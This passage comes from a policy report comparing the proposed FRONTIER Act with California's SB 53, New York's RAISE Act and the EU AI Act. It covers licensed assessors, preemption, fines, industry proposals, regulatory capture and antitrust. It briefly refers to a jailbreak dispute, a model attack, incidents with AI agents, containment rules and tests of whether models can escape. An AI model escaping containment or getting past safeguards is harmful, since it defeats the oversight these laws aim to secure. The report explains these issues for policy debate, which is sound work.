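The bill would not necessarily have helped Anthropic win the argument about the jailbreak, either. Anthropic's best evidence was that older models could find the same software flaws. The bill excludes information that people can already get from sources other than general-purpose AI models, so Anthropic could have pointed to a textbook or a public database of exploits, but not to another company's chatbot. Anthropic could still have argued that Amazon's technique came nowhere near the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

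### What the assessors could not do

An assessor could recommend changes but not order them. The company would have 14 days to explain its plan for responding, and the assessor would then say whether the plan was adequate. The bill sets penalties for failing to hire an assessor, blocking its access or misleading officials, but none specifically for rejecting the assessor's advice. The under secretary must write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, so the system's strength would depend heavily on those rules.

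Each developer would also choose its own assessor. Only a few companies are big enough for the top tier, so an assessor that lost one client could lose a large share of its income. The bill tries to address this by requiring assessors to show they are independent of the AI industry and to disclose their funding. An assessor could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored it. GAO would report every year on whether assessors were really independent.

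Lawsuits would put little extra pressure on assessors. A licensed assessor could not be sued over a catastrophe except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. A bank that lost $2 billion because of an assessor's carelessness would have no claim against the assessor. This protection may persuade qualified firms to take on dangerous work that insurers would otherwise refuse to cover, but it also removes one of the usual reasons for an auditor to be careful.

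The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest companies would have a year from the first licence to hire an assessor. Even if officials issued a licence on the day the rules came out, a company could wait about 18 months after the law passed before hiring one. The bill sets no deadline for the first licence, so a shortage of qualified applicants could delay the system indefinitely.

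Some risky developers might also fall into too low a tier. A company that spent $3 billion on research but had no product to sell would fall short of the $50 million revenue threshold, so it would not need a safety framework or an audit. If it never released a model, it would not have to publish a report either, though it would still have to report incidents. Officials could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them, so if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

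### Where the bill stands

The FRONTIER Act is not law. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pushing for a committee to amend and vote on it in September. After the Hugging Face attack, he also wanted to add rules on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). The bill as introduced requires companies to describe how they respond to incidents, but does not set minimum rules for test environments.

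Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act is not known to have had a floor vote since, including in the weeks after the November elections. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

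In the Senate, Democrats Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on September 24 that would instead create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). The maximum penalty would be $250,000 per violation per day, a quarter of the FRONTIER Act's usual maximum. A permanent board could build its own expertise and would not need to wait for a market in private assessors, but it would have to compete with AI companies for staff.

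Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds took a quicker route in their October letter by asking the administration itself to strengthen standards and testing. Officials could do some of this under CAISI's existing agreements, but they would still have no general power to fine a company that refused to take part.

### State laws

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that includes how the company protects the parameters of unreleased models from theft. The company writes its own framework, but the law requires the company to follow it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require an outside audit.

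New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours. Its maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

California has not publicly fined a developer under SB 53. Its lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack relies mainly on claims of deception and public nuisance, which the state could have made before SB 53. The attorney general may have thought the older laws offered a better chance of winning or stronger penalties. But those laws are less specific, so a judge will have to decide, years after the event, what careful testing required.

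The FRONTIER Act would limit laws like these. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says the bill aims to displace closely related laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could no longer set their own rules for AI developers on disclosing catastrophic risks, undergoing independent audits or reporting incidents. They could still enforce laws that apply to everyone, so the bill would probably still allow cases like California's nuisance claim. State attorneys general could also choose to receive companies' reports and sue over violations of the federal rules. This would matter if a president did not want to penalise a friendly company.

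One national rule would save companies from reporting the same incident to several states in different ways. But the FRONTIER Act would limit state laws as soon as it passed, while companies would have up to a year to publish their federal safety frameworks. Until then, California might be unable to enforce the framework rules it already has. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping state laws in force until the federal duties begin.

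An earlier draft would have blocked state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The July bill's limits on the states have no end date, so the limits would continue even if the federal rules became outdated.

### The European Union

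The EU has the strongest powers of any government in this comparison. Its AI Act puts extra duties on the developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". This category normally includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Their developers must test the models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the computers they run on from attack. The law covers foreign companies that offer their models in Europe.

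Companies have had these duties since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) explains that the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, access models to evaluate them and order changes. The Commission can also restrict access to a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

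| | California | New York | European Union | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | No |
| Security duty | Publish and follow a plan to protect unreleased models | Similar to California's | Adequately protect the model and its hardware | Publish and follow a plan; independent assessment for the largest companies |
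| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay | 72 hours |
| Who can seek or impose fines | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission | US attorney general and participating states |
| Usual maximum | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation per day |

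A fixed daily fine puts the least pressure on the richest companies. For a developer with $50 billion in annual turnover, the European maximum would be $1.5 billion. At $1 million a day, one continuing violation of the FRONTIER Act would take more than four years to cost as much. For a developer that only just qualified for the top American tier, with $5 billion in revenue over three years, the same daily fine would be about 22% of its average daily revenue.

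The European AI Office has begun enforcement by requesting information from companies. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills reports that more than 30 companies received requests about safety, security and copyright on September 1. The Commission is not known to have fined a frontier developer or withdrawn a model under its new powers.

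On September 11, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to get their advanced models under control. He warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Despite its strong powers, the EU got no early warning of the July attack. Brando Benifei, who led work on the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post and called on the AI Office to be more active, according to 高. The attack came a few weeks before the office could enforce the law, so it is a poor test of how well the system works now. A better test will be whether companies tell Brussels about the next serious incident before they tell the public.

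A European ban could keep a model away from European customers, but the developer could keep training and testing it in the United States. If a company withdrew its best model from Europe, defenders there would lose access to it, while attackers elsewhere might still have it.

### What the companies ask for

Leading AI companies now say they want some binding rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. He opposes a general pause, but under his plan the government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

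This goes further than the Joint Commitment, which does not let anyone outside a company stop its work. It also goes further than the FRONTIER Act in that the waiting period would apply without proof of imminent danger. A wait of two or three months would give outside testers more time than the 30 days in the June executive order.

OpenAI's plan, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June, leaves more to the developers. It argues that the big choices about advanced AI should be made through democratic processes, and suggests building on voluntary commitments and the companies' work with CAISI. But as Khan pointed out, developers would still write their own safety rules. OpenAI later called for compulsory security requirements, which would set a minimum that companies could not write for themselves.

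### Do such rules protect the biggest companies?

David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture is when companies shape regulation to serve their own interests. The cost of lawyers, auditors and months of testing may keep small competitors out of a market, while a large company can afford it.

The charge has some basis. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were unhappy with the secrecy of the August testing framework. Desai, whose firm might profit from more auditing, also warns that expensive assessments could shut small developers out.

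The FRONTIER Act avoids much of this problem. A start-up that spends $200 million on AI over three years would not need an audit or a licensed assessor, even if it trained a model above the computing threshold. The cost would fall mainly on the companies that Sacks suspects of wanting protection. The under secretary would also have to publish draft rules for comment, so small companies could object before the rules became final.

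It is harder to judge whether Amodei's waiting period would protect the leading companies. The waiting period would slow whichever company had the strongest model and give its rivals more time to catch up. But it could also suit the leading companies as a group, since each could spend less on competing if it knew the others had to wait too. The answer depends mostly on details such as who decides that a model is "much stronger" and whether an outsider can challenge that decision.

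A rule that serves a company's interests can also serve the public. Airlines may welcome safety rules that keep careless competitors out, and passengers benefit as well. Regulatory capture is more likely when companies control the details of the rules or the public cannot see those details. Published criteria, independent assessors and penalties that apply to the largest companies would all make capture harder.

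### When competitors agree on rules

Companies that set rules together can also break antitrust law. In the United States, competitors may not make agreements that unreasonably limit competition. Courts usually judge the legality of an agreement on product standards by its effects. They are much stricter when competitors agree to fix prices or hold back supply.

The six signatories could probably agree lawfully on a common way to test whether a model can escape, because each could still decide when to release its products and customers would gain a way to compare them. If the six agreed that nobody would release a stronger model before June, customers would lose several months of competition. A court might find that agreement illegal even if the companies wanted to prevent an accident.

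On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers brought such a case against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They say the public support of the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). The subscribers will have to show that there was an agreement, and public statements by rivals do not prove one.

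Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said safety work need not wait for one. Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for its *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. Regulators could specify which topics companies may discuss, such as test methods and incidents, and which to avoid, such as release dates and prices. An exemption would protect companies more fully, but they could use it to hide a deal that had little to do with safety.

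The regular meetings in the Joint Commitment would be legally safest if the companies limited them to shared tests and security practices. White House involvement does not automatically make an agreement between competitors legal. If Congress required every developer to wait before using a much stronger model, each company would be obeying the law and would not need a deal with its rivals. This is a strong practical reason to prefer legislation over a pledge for limits on releases or training.
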